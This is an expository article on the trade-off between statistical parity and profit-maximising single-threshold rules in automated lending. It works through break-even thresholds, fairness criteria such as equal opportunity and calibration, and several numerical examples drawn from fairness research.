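# Statistical parity and utility-maximising classification in automated lending

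## Loan decisions, break-even thresholds and equal approval rates

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires that every group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. In lending, that decision is loan approval, and most of the debate concerns race and sex. A lender that approves every loan it expects to profit from will usually fail this standard. Groups differ in income, savings and borrowing history, so a model that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying tends to give one group higher estimates than another, and that group is approved more often. The lender can equalise the rates only by refusing some loans it expects to profit from or making some it expects to lose money on.

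### How an automated lender decides

Fifty years ago, Americans usually applied for loans in person at a bank, where a loan officer had wide discretion over approval and price. Many lenders now leave both decisions to software. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large US online platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans without human involvement.

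The applicant supplies data, and the lender adds more from other sources; lending models can take in thousands of variables. A model trained on past loans turns the data into a score, which corresponds to an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender then compares this estimate with a threshold, the lowest probability at which it will lend, and approves or refuses the loan.

The estimates are rough. Coots and colleagues could not obtain the platform's own score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the substitute ranked the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy may be limited partly because only people who got a loan have a repayment record, so the model had to rank borrowers who had already passed the lender's screening.

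A credit score that is not itself a probability can be converted into a repayment probability by finding the share of people with that score who repaid in the past. FICO scores, the best-known in the United States, run from 300 to 850. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and counted a person as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, 18% defaulted by this measure. The same cut-off corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on any single new loan, so a repayment probability is hard to interpret without knowing which repayments it covers.

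### The break-even point

Where should the threshold sit? Write p for the estimated probability that the applicant repays, g for what the lender gains if that happens, and l for what it loses on a default. The expected profit on the loan is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

The loan breaks even where this is zero, which happens when p × (g + l) = l. So the break-even point, c, is

c = l / (g + l)

Suppose a loan earns the lender 1 unit if the borrower repays and costs it 4 units on a default. The break-even repayment probability is then c = 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8. Of ten borrowers who each have an 80% chance of repaying, on average eight repay and bring in 8 units, and two default and cost 8, so the lender breaks even. The lender's expected return is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 units on an applicant with a 0.9 probability of repaying, and 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 units on an applicant with a 0.7 probability.

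The break-even point c depends only on the ratio of l to g. Hardt and colleagues assume that a loan to a defaulter costs the lender 82/18 times as much as a missed loan to someone who would have paid, which puts c at 0.82. A higher interest rate raises g and so lowers c. If the loan above earned 2 and still lost 4, c would fall to about 0.67. Lenders do use price in this way, and the platform in the audit sets a higher target return for borrowers on whom it expects bigger losses. Its losses also vary with when a borrower defaults, since someone who stops paying in month thirty has already repaid most of the money. Arguments about approval rates mostly hold the price and the loss fixed, so c is the same for every applicant.

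Utility is whatever a decision-maker is trying to maximise, which for a lender is expected profit. The rule "approve everyone whose p is at least c" is the utility-maximising classifier because it approves every loan with a positive expected profit and rejects every loan with a negative one. The rule does not use group membership. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same set-up, in which an individual's expected utility depends on the estimated repayment probability.

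### Comparing two groups

An invented example helps distinguish the fairness criteria. A lender with a break-even point of 0.8 receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Its crude model gives only two estimates, 0.9 and 0.4, both accurate in both groups. The lender approves everyone at 0.9 and refuses everyone at 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an estimate of 0.9 (approved) | 800 | 400 |
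| Applicants with an estimate of 0.4 (refused) | 200 | 600 |
| Would repay if lent to | 800 | 600 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

The approval rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the lender approves, is 80% in group A and 40% in group B. The base rate, the share who would repay if given a loan, is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The threshold turns a 20-point gap in base rates into a 40-point gap in approval rates. A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

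Statistical parity requires

Pr(approved | group A) = Pr(approved | group B)

Statistical parity means that a person picked at random from one group has the same chance of a loan as a person picked at random from the other. The definition does not depend on repayment or on which members of each group get the loans. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a direct way to achieve parity by setting a separate credit-score threshold for each group and adjusting the thresholds until the acceptance rates are equal.

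Few lenders would match the rates exactly, so one needs a measure of the gap. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) gives the two usual ones. The difference between the approval rates should be close to 0, and the ratio of one rate to the other should be close to 1. In the example the difference is 40 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5. The two measures can rank lenders differently. A lender that approves 4% of one group and 2% of another has a difference of only 2 points but a ratio of 0.5, while one that approves 95% and 80% has a difference of 15 points but a ratio of 0.84. Computer scientists sometimes call the ratio "disparate impact", which in law is a theory under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because its effects are unequal and unjustified.

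A common rule of thumb for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, from American hiring guidelines of 1978. In the text published by the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender, with a ratio of 0.5, fails this test, and the lender with rates of 95% and 80% passes. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. The guidelines' standing is in doubt. OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, removed its references to them after the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that they are unlawful. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action on rescinding part of them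 for November 2026.

The calculation can be used without the guidelines, and people who audit lenders routinely do so under the name "adverse impact ratio". Coots and colleagues call it the most common approach to judging algorithmic lending, but point out that a low ratio may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. The invented lender, for example, has a ratio of 0.5 even though its estimates are right and it treats any two people with the same estimate identically.

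Other criteria do look at repayment. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires

Pr(approved | would repay, group A) = Pr(approved | would repay, group B)

An applicant who would in fact pay the loan back has the same chance of getting it whichever group he or she belongs to. The invented lender fails here as well, with 90% against 60%. Equalized odds, from the same paper, keeps that condition and adds a matching one for people who would default:

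Pr(approved | would default, group A) = Pr(approved | would default, group B)

Equalized odds requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and that the same hold for applicants who would default. The lender approves 40% of defaulters in group A and 10% in group B, so defaulters in group A also benefit more often from the lender's mistakes.

Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, define it for risk scores in the criminal courts, and in lending terms it requires, for every score s,

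Pr(would repay | score s, group A) = Pr(would repay | score s, group B)

Scores are calibrated across groups if a given score means the same chance of repaying in every group. The invented lender's scores meet this condition, since nine in ten people with a score of 0.9 repay in each group. Real models can fail to meet it, as in the audit, where the substitute model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. Since the platform prices loans by estimated risk, the auditors concluded that it had been charging Black borrowers too little for their actual risk and women too much.

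One lender can thus satisfy calibration and break every other criterion on the list. Some of the criteria also exclude each other. Let b be a group's base rate, t the approval rate among those who would repay and f the approval rate among those who would default. The group's overall approval rate is then

b × t + (1 − b) × f

If a lender meets equalized odds, the approval rate among people who would repay (t) is the same in both groups, and so is the approval rate among people who would default (f). The groups' overall approval rates then differ by (the gap in b) × (t − f), where b is the share of a group who would repay. If b differs between the groups, statistical parity can hold only when t = f, which means that people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would default.

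*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives a mortgage example of this case. At one setting of the lender's rule, both groups have the same error rates and the same approval rate, so the rule is fair by all three measures. But it approves 30% of non-payers and rejects 70% of payers, so every applicant has a 30% chance of approval whether or not they would repay. At a more useful setting, which rejects only 30% of payers, the two groups have different approval rates. A third setting makes the approval rates equal again, but the groups then differ in how often non-payers are approved.

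### Why leaving out race and sex does not equalise the rates

The lender in the audit never sees an applicant's race or sex, because US fair-lending law keeps both out of its models. A model with no race column will still produce different predictions for different races if where people live correlates with both their race and their repayment. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, uses ZIP codes as a counterexample to what it calls the folk theory of fair machine learning, the idea that a model without this information cannot favour one group.

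Hardt and colleagues call features that stand in for a person's group "redundant encodings". A lender cannot simply delete them, because nobody can list them all. The textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives occupation as a stand-in for gender, and adds that several features that each reveal only a little about a person's group can together identify it accurately.

Even a model with no stand-ins for race would give unequal approval rates. Hardt and colleagues describe a case in which repayment depends only on wealth, so race adds no information once wealth is known. No score can then predict repayment better than one based on wealth alone. A lender using that score will still approve a smaller share of the poorer group, and could prevent this only by discarding the one fact that predicts repayment.

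In their credit-score data, ignoring race changed little. They compared a lender that sets the most profitable cut-off for each race separately with one that uses a single cut-off for everyone. The single cut-off earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Under both policies, Black people who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters.

### Public benefits, and the question in dispute

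A benefits agency may also use estimated probabilities to choose which applicants to help, or which existing claims to check for error or fraud. Its utility is the need it meets or the money it recovers, rather than profit. The same break-even rule applies, but no market sets the values of g and l. Corbett-Davies and colleagues face the same difficulty with pretrial detention. Their rule is to detain a defendant when the probability of a violent crime exceeds c, the number of crimes a detention must prevent on average to be worthwhile, and somebody has to choose that number. For benefit awards, the approval rate becomes an award rate. For fraud checks, selection is a burden, so the favourable decision is not to be checked.

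The most profitable or most useful rule may approve one group far more often than another. Writers give four main answers to whether the decision-maker should then change it, and at whose expense.

- Hold every applicant to the same threshold, and accept whatever approval rates result.
- Equalise the approval rates themselves, even though the decision-maker gives up some utility.
- Equalise approval only among the people who would repay, as Hardt and colleagues propose.
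- Improve the data and the models first, since better estimates would remove much of the conflict.

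## Why profit and equal approval rates conflict

A lender can equalise two groups' approval rates in many ways, including by lottery. The cost of parity is the difference between the most the lender could earn if it did not have to equalise the rates and the most it could earn if it did.

### The best rule with and without parity

Corbett-Davies and colleagues solved this problem for pretrial detention. Their proof carries over to loans if "detain" becomes "approve" and the chance of a violent crime becomes the chance of repayment. Since c = l / (g + l), the expected profit on a loan, p × g − (1 − p) × l, equals

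(g + l) × (p − c)

Profit is proportional to the difference between p and c, so without a constraint, the utility-maximising rule applies a single threshold, c, to all applicants.

Under statistical parity, the most profitable rule has one threshold for each group, and the thresholds generally differ. Suppose the lender has decided to approve 55% of each group. Expected profit rises with the probability of repayment, p, so the lender should approve the 55% of each group who are most likely to repay, which means setting a threshold on p within that group. If it picked any other 55%, it would be refusing someone more likely to repay than someone it approves in the same group. Swapping those two decisions would raise expected profit without changing the approval rate.

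The lender then has only the common approval rate left to choose. As that rate rises, the lender approves weaker applicants in both groups, so each extra percentage point adds less profit than the one before. Profit therefore rises to a peak at a single best rate and then falls.

The proof assumes that no cluster of applicants shares exactly the same estimate. In real data, applicants often do share scores, and a threshold can coincide with a shared score. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) showed in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* that the best rule may then have to choose at random among the applicants exactly at the threshold.

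The theorem also leaves out the long-term effects of decisions, which is why Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the quantity they maximise "immediate utility". It assumes that the probabilities are correct. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) reports that researchers disagree on whether the conflict is inevitable, with some tracing it to real differences between groups in their chances of success and others to records that are biased against the disadvantaged group.

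The result is very general within those limits. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended it to partial parity, where the lender must narrow the gap in approval rates but need not close it. They also showed that the best available trade-off is the same whether a lender alters its training data, its training objective or the decisions of a finished model. The trade-off depends only on how repayment probabilities are distributed in each group and on what the lender gains and loses. Their swap argument may not hold if the fairness measure counts how much each decision helps or harms the applicant, rather than just the approval rate. The best rule can then favour the people least likely to succeed.

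A lender can apply group thresholds without seeing an applicant's group, because other features can stand in for it. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a trained model that did so. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) worked out the best rule for this situation, which shifts each applicant's threshold according to how likely they are, given their other data, to belong to each group.

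### How high the common approval rate should be

Write n_A and n_B for the number of applicants in each group, and t_A and t_B for the thresholds that produce some common approval rate. Now raise that rate very slightly. The lender takes on extra people from group A in proportion to n_A, all with a repayment probability of about t_A, and extra people from group B in proportion to n_B, at about t_B. The change in profit is proportional to

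n_A × (t_A − c) + n_B × (t_B − c)

If this sum is positive, the lender should raise the rate further, and if it is negative, the lender has gone too far. At the best rate it is zero, which rearranges to

(n_A × t_A + n_B × t_B) / (n_A + n_B) = c

The group thresholds, weighted by group size, average to the break-even point c. So unless both thresholds equal c, one is above it and the other below. The lender then refuses some applicants it expects to profit from in the group with the higher threshold, and accepts some it expects to lose money on in the other group.

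*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) derives the equivalent condition for scores that come in bands. The lender keeps approving more applicants as long as the next applicants from both groups, weighted by group size, yield a combined profit.

Zeng and colleagues set one group's threshold at c + s/n_A and the other's at c − s/n_B, with s chosen to make the approval rates equal. The smaller group's threshold therefore moves further from c. If group A has nine times as many applicants as group B and group A's threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.81, group B's falls from 0.80 to 0.71. Moving the smaller group's threshold further reduces the lender's profit less, because a given change in a small group's approval rate involves few loans. With three or more groups, the average threshold weighted by group size is still c.

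### A worked example

This example uses the earlier loan, with a gain of 1, a loss of 4 and c at 0.8. The lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and its model sorts them correctly into five bands.

| Repayment probability | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 250 | 150 |
| 0.84 | 0.2 | 200 | 200 |
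| 0.74 | −0.3 | 150 | 250 |
| 0.60 | −1.0 | 100 | 300 |

The base rate is 85.2% in group A and 76.4% in group B. An unconstrained lender approves the top three bands in both groups, so it approves 75% of group A and 45% of group B. It earns 405 from group A and 195 from group B, or 600 in all.

To find the best rule under parity, the lender can start by approving 45% of each group. Raising the common rate by one percentage point adds ten people from each group. The lender earns 5 on the ten from group A, who are in the 0.90 band, and loses 3 on the ten from group B, who are in the 0.74 band. Each such increase therefore adds 2 to profit until the rate reaches 55%, where group A's 0.90 band runs out. The next ten people from group A have a repayment probability of 0.84, so the lender would earn only 2 on them, which does not cover the 3 lost on group B. The best common rate is therefore 55%.

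The best parity rule therefore approves 55% of each group and earns 365 + 165 = 530, which is 70 (11.7%) less than the maximum. Unlike the unconstrained lender, a lender following this rule refuses the 200 people in group A's 0.84 band, which reduces profit by 40, and lends to 100 of the 250 people in group B's 0.74 band, which reduces it by another 30. The number of loans falls from 1,200 to 1,100. Of the 200 people newly refused, 168 would have repaid, and 74 of the 100 newly approved will repay.

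Group B's threshold is now 0.74. For the two thresholds to average 0.8, group A's has to be 0.86, which is just high enough to exclude the 0.84 band. The lender therefore refuses group A applicants with an 84% chance of repaying while accepting some group B applicants with a 74% chance. It has to pick 100 of the 250 applicants in group B's 0.74 band, and it cannot tell them apart.

Equal opportunity costs the lender slightly less than parity in this example. The lender again approves group A's top two bands, which contain 513 of the group's 852 repayers, or 60.2%. To match that share in group B, it must approve 460 of the 764 repayers. The top three bands contain 399, and it reaches the other 61 by lending to about 82 people in the 0.74 band. Profit is about 535. The difference from parity is small because the base rates are fairly close.

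The lender could also leave group A alone and raise group B's approval rate to 75%. That would mean lending to everyone in group B's 0.74 band and to 50 people in its 0.60 band, at a cost of 125. Leaving group B alone and cutting group A's approval rate to 45% would cost 90.

| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Expected profit | Loss against the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.8 | 75% | 45% | 600 | none |
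| Equal opportunity | 55% | 53.2% | 535 | 10.8% |
| Statistical parity, cheapest way | 55% | 55% | 530 | 11.7% |
| Parity by lowering group A only | 45% | 45% | 510 | 15.0% |
| Parity by raising group B only | 75% | 75% | 475 | 20.8% |

The size of the loss depends on these invented numbers. Using real pretrial data from Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that released defendants would commit 9% more violent crime under parity, with the number of people detained held fixed.

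Whether equal approval rates help the disadvantaged group, B, or only reduce lending to group A depends heavily on group size. Suppose the five bands and the proportions in each stay the same, but group A supplies 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants. The most profitable common rate is then 75%. The lender leaves group A's approval rate unchanged, raises group B's from 45% to 75%, and loses 3.3% of its profit. If group B supplies the 1,800 instead, the most profitable common rate is 45%. The lender then cuts group A's rate from 75% to 45%, approves nobody extra in group B, and loses 4.2% of its profit.

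### Meeting a looser standard

A lender may aim only to meet the four-fifths ratio. In the example with equal groups, the ratio starts at 45/75, or 0.6. The lender can reach 0.8 by making 150 more loans in the 0.74 band, which raises group B's approval rate to 60% and reduces profit to 555. Or it can cut group A's rate to 56.25% and keep group B's at 45%, for a profit of 562.5.

The cheapest way to pass the four-fifths test therefore helps nobody in group B. The lender passes by refusing, on average, 187.5 people in group A who have an 84% chance of repaying. Each refusal costs 0.2 in expected profit, while lending to someone in group B with a 74% chance of repaying costs 0.3. This is levelling down, and whether it counts against parity itself is disputed. Passing by lending to 150 more people in group B, 111 of whom would repay, costs only 7.5 more, or 1.25% of the maximum profit.

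The lender's choice depends on repayment probabilities near the threshold. If the 200 people in group A's third band had a repayment probability of 0.86 instead of 0.84, each refusal would cost 0.3, and lending more to group B would be cheaper.

A lender judged by the gap in percentage points would behave similarly. The gap starts at 30 points. The lender can close the first 20 by refusing people in group A, which reduces profit by 2 per point, and only then turns to group B, where each of the last 10 points reduces profit by 3. Zeng and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally for error rates, which rise more with each point removed the closer the groups already are. The argument also works for profit, because profit too is a sum over the applicants a lender approves. In the example, a lender that went two-thirds of the way to parity would have refused 200 people in group A and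 approved nobody new in group B.

The choice of fairness standard can rule out refusing people in group A just to narrow the gap. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish egalitarian fairness, which measures the difference between groups, from Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which measures how the worse-off group is doing. Refusing people in group A narrows the difference but does nothing for group B's approval rate, so under the Rawlsian standard a lender never has a reason to lower any group's approvals. However, reaching any given gap costs the lender more under this standard.

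### A lower limit on errors

The worked example has a crude model, and a natural hope is that a good enough model would make the conflict disappear. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit that applies to every model. Count an error whenever the lender approves someone who would default or refuses someone who would repay, and let a group's error rate be the share of its applicants for whom this happens. Under statistical parity,

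error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |b_A − b_B|

where b_A and b_B are the base rates. The two error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more.

Suppose 85% of a group would repay and the lender approves 55%. Even if every approved applicant repays, the lender has refused another 30% of the group who would also have repaid. A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its base rate and its approval rate. Under parity both groups have the same approval rate, r, so their error rates add up to at least the distance from b_A to r plus the distance from r to b_B. That sum cannot be less than the distance from b_A to b_B.

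In the worked example, the gap in base rates is 8.8 points. If the lender could foresee exactly who will repay, then without a parity requirement it would approve 852 people in group A and 764 in group B, make no errors and earn 1,616. Under parity, it would lose least by refusing 88 people in group A who would have repaid, which costs 88, or 5.4%. Its error rate would be 8.8% in group A and zero in group B, which together equal the minimum possible under parity with this gap. Perfect foresight halves the relative cost of parity here, but cannot remove it while the base rates differ. It also makes parity a pure case of levelling down, because group A loses loans and group B gains none.

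For a lender with an ordinary model, the lower limit on the sum of the two groups' error rates is too low to matter much. Under the best parity rule in the worked example, the error rates are 37.6% in group A and 36.8% in group B. Their sum, 74.4%, is more than eight times the limit, mostly because a lender using a threshold near 0.8 turns away many people who would have repaid.

The limit also counts both kinds of error equally, which a lender does not. In every band of the example, people are more likely to repay than to default, so approving everybody produces the fewest errors. That rule satisfies parity, and its error rates add up to only 38.4%, but it would earn 80, compared with 600 for the unconstrained lender. A small loss of accuracy under parity can therefore come with a large loss of profit.

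Zhao and Gordon's limit applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, which counts both groups equally whatever their sizes, so a model with a low overall error rate can still do badly for a small minority. When parity is only approximate, the minimum sum is the gap in base rates minus the gap in approval rates. They tested the limit by predicting from US census data whether people earned $50,000 or more, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. As they trained a model to hide sex more strongly, the gap between the rates at which it predicted a high income for men and for women fell from 18.9 points to 2.8, and the sum of the two error rates rose from 27.5% to 36.0%.

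### Why equal base rates do not remove the conflict

If the base rates are equal, Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error is zero, but parity can still reduce a lender's profit. Lenders decide on individual estimates, and two groups with the same average can have very different spreads around it, so the most profitable cutoff can approve them at different rates.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each have a base rate of 85%. Everyone in the uniform group has a repayment probability of 0.85, while half of the mixed group have a probability of 0.96 and the other half 0.74. With a break-even point of 0.8, the lender approves all of the uniform group but only half of the mixed group, and earns 250 + 400 = 650. The cheapest way to reach parity is to refuse half of the uniform group, which costs 125, or 19% of the profit. Parity costs a smaller share of the profit in the worked example, even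 though the base rates there differ.

The direction of the gap depends on the break-even point. If larger losses raised it to 0.9, the lender would refuse everyone in the uniform group but still approve half of the mixed one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated populations of equal average risk. One has more people at the high-risk end, so more of its members exceed a single detention threshold.

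A group's approval rate depends on everyone in it, including people far from the threshold, but the lender's standard can be inferred only from how it treats people close to the threshold. Approval rates, whether equal or unequal, therefore do not prove whether the lender applies the same standard to each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) discuss this problem under the name infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

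The spread also depends on how much the lender knows. If it could not tell the two halves of the mixed group apart, it would estimate 0.85 for everyone in that group, and the approval rates would be equal. The estimates would still be calibrated, though less useful. Having less information can just as easily hurt a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated, but it refuses creditworthy people because they live in a high-risk area.

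The conflict disappears exactly when the same share of each group has a repayment probability above the break-even point c. The single threshold then satisfies parity, and the lender gives up no profit. This happens when the two groups have the same distribution of repayment probabilities, when base rates are equal and the lender can predict perfectly who will repay, or when the break-even point is so low that everyone qualifies. It can also happen by coincidence. Suppose half of one group has a repayment probability of 0.95 and half 0.60, while half of another has 0.85 and half 0.50. The base rates are 77.5% and 67.5%, but with a break-even point of 0.8 the lender approves exactly half of each group.

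Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that such cases are possible but think an exact match unlikely in practice. A change in the break-even point could also end the match. If it rose to 0.9, the lender would still approve half the group with the higher base rate but no one in the other.

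## The case for one threshold for every applicant

Defenders of a single threshold accept that it will usually produce unequal approval rates between groups. They hold that a lender treats people equally when it requires the same minimum chance of repaying from every applicant, whatever their group.

### The same standard for everyone

In the earlier example with five bands of applicants, the most profitable parity rule refused people in group A who were safer than some of the borrowers it accepted in group B. They would have got loans if they had been in group B. A single threshold never refuses an applicant while accepting a riskier one, and it never refuses anyone on whom the lender expects a profit.

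Corbett-Davies and Goel state the principle as treating similarly risky people similarly, and connect it with the economist Gary Becker. In the 1950s Becker described decision-makers who sacrifice profit to avoid dealing with a group, either from prejudice or because they don't know how good its members are. A lender whose break-even point is a 0.8 chance of repayment sacrifices profit in this way if it demands 0.9 from one group, but not if it holds everyone to 0.8, however much approval rates differ between groups.

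The threshold also matters to borrowers, because defaulting brings fees and penalties and makes future credit harder to get. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the wider effects fall mostly on the borrower's own community, as when a foreclosure lowers the value of neighbours' homes. If these costs and benefits are about the same for everyone, the threshold that is best for the whole population is also best for each group. Parity then harms both groups by making the threshold too strict for one and too lenient for the other.

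There is a little evidence that people ordinarily judge fairness in the same way. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate versions of an imaginary cancer-detection system. When participants knew of no difference between two races, they preferred versions that were equally accurate for both. After seeing that models trained separately on each race differed in accuracy, they often rated the version that kept the difference as fairer. The study was small, recruited largely among engineers and data scientists, and asked about accuracy rather than who should get a loan.

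### Why group averages are poor evidence of a double standard

The unconstrained lender in the five-band example applies a threshold of 0.8 to every applicant. An auditor who knew which applicants would repay would find these figures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 75% | 45% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 79.9% | 52.2% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 46.6% | 21.6% |
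| Default rate among approved borrowers | 9.2% | 11.3% |

The lender is equally strict with both groups, approving everyone at 0.84 and refusing everyone at 0.74. Group B's lower approval rate makes the lender look stricter with that group, while the higher default rate among its approved borrowers makes the lender look more lenient, since it seems to be accepting worse risks there. Both differences arise because group A has more people in the safest band, who raise its approval rate and lower its default rate even though no plausible threshold would exclude them.

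The same thing happens with real data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied a single risk threshold to Florida pretrial records, set to detain 30% of defendants. It would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found that a model for the same county ranked Black defendants by risk slightly better than white ones (0.76 against 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), which suggests that lower accuracy for Black defendants does not explain the gap in mistaken detentions. They could close the gap by deliberately making Black defendants' scores less accurate, but only once the model ranked them barely better than chance, at 0.57. The model then selected Black defendants for detention largely by chance, rather than detaining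 the riskiest.

A lender with unequal approval rates may still be discriminating. It could be secretly holding group B to a stricter threshold, so the gap is a reason to examine decisions near the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped to produce differences in risk, but they argue that a risk estimate can still be accurate and that calling it unfair because of that history is misleading. Whether repayment records are accurate enough to support this defence is a separate dispute.

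### When equal rates hurt every group

In medicine, for example, a blood test can catch diabetes early, but it takes patients time and money. One estimate is that people typically benefit from the test if their risk is above 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, estimated the risk of 18,000 American adults from their age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. With a 1.5% threshold, 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of White patients would be tested, or about 85% overall.

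To test 85% of every group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. White patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would then take a test that, on average, does them more harm than good, while Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a test that would help them. In a 2023 revision of their paper with three more authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel ran a similar calculation on about 15,000 people. Their screening rates were lower, at 81% for Asian and 69% for White patients, but equalising them had the same effect, because testing 75% of both groups required thresholds of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients.

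The screening argument may not carry over fully to loans. In screening, the patient bears most of the burden and gets most of the benefit, and there are enough tests that one person's test takes nothing from anyone else. The revised paper limits this argument to such cases and says that agreement about what a decision is worth may be the exception. The 1.5% threshold is the patient's own break-even point, whereas a lending threshold of 0.8 is the lender's. A White patient sent for a needless test to equalise rates is worse off, but a group B applicant who gets a loan at 0.74 may be better off, although the lender is not.

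### Keeping the predictor accurate

The case for a single threshold is easy to confuse with a claim about prediction that often appears alongside it. *Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 paper by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (not the 2025 work of the same title), argues that a preference for fairness should not change how one estimates the chance of success, but may change how one uses the estimate, including by setting different thresholds for different groups. In the paper's college-admissions example, including variables such as race in the model could improve both equity and efficiency. A lender could therefore accept this argument in full and still equalise its approval rates.

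The same four authors set out the theory in Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. A planner with a limited number of places gives each group g a weight w_g, which is higher if good outcomes in that group matter more to her. She ranks everyone by w_g × p and works down the list until the places run out at some value k. An applicant therefore succeeds if

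p > k / w_g

If k is 0.8 and the weights are 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.64. The weights affect only these thresholds. However much the planner cares about equity, she wants the most accurate p, because a worse estimate only makes the ranking less accurate. This holds even if the records are biased, as long as they carry some information, but she needs a view of how biased they are so that she can correct for it.

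This second claim is a problem for a single threshold on scores that leave out race. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, a nominal threshold of 1.5% in a race-blind diabetes model amounts to roughly 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimate that the blind model would leave out nearly 14% of Asian patients who would benefit from a test and include about 9% of White patients who would not. US lenders' models leave out race and sex, so a lender that requires the same score of everyone may not be requiring the same chance of repaying, as the personal-loan audit found. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the loss from blinding is sometimes small, and that the legal and social benefits of blinding can outweigh the loss.

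### One threshold with unequal information

A decision-maker can also discriminate on purpose while using scores that look accurate and a single threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine one who wants to release every white defendant, in a setting where 20% of both Black and white defendants would reoffend. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, gives every white defendant a score of 20%, and detains anyone above 30%. The scores are calibrated, since defendants with a score of 20% reoffend equally often in both groups, but he detains only Black defendants.

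A lender can also exclude a group by ignoring information about its members, as the bank described earlier did by scoring applicants on their neighbourhood. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants are identical, with 400 people at a 0.9 chance of repaying, 200 at 0.75 and 400 at 0.6. The lender scores group A on income and credit history but group B only on neighbourhood, so everyone in group B gets the group's average, 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, it approves 400 people in group A and nobody in group B. Ignoring information pulls a group's scores towards its average, which helps the group if the average passes the threshold and hurts it if not.

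Defenders of a single threshold have a good answer to the deliberate version. Each of the 400 good risks in group B was worth 0.5 units, so the lender gave up 200 units of profit, which is the behaviour Becker described. The equal standard must therefore mean applying one threshold to the best available estimates for everyone.

That answer is weaker if the lender never had the information. If collecting income and credit data on group B cost more than 0.2 units per applicant, a profit-maximising lender would not collect them, and would keep refusing those 400 people without any ill will. Corbett-Davies and Goel leave it to policymakers to decide when better data are worth the expense.

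An outsider cannot detect deliberately blurred scores from scores and repayment records alone, because they look just like scores from poor data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that someone has to inspect the algorithm itself. Rambachan and colleagues propose that regulators see the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, and then let firms use any characteristic that predicts the outcome. This eliminates discrimination in their model, but the model assumes that groups with the same other characteristics do not differ on average, that the regulator's only aim is to end discrimination, and that everyone agrees on the outcome to predict.

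### Paying for help by other means

If the threshold stays the same for everyone, the group with fewer loans needs some other form of help. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that courts could collect more data, detain fewer people of every race, or replace jail with supervision. In lending, the counterparts would be better data, subsidies and guarantees.

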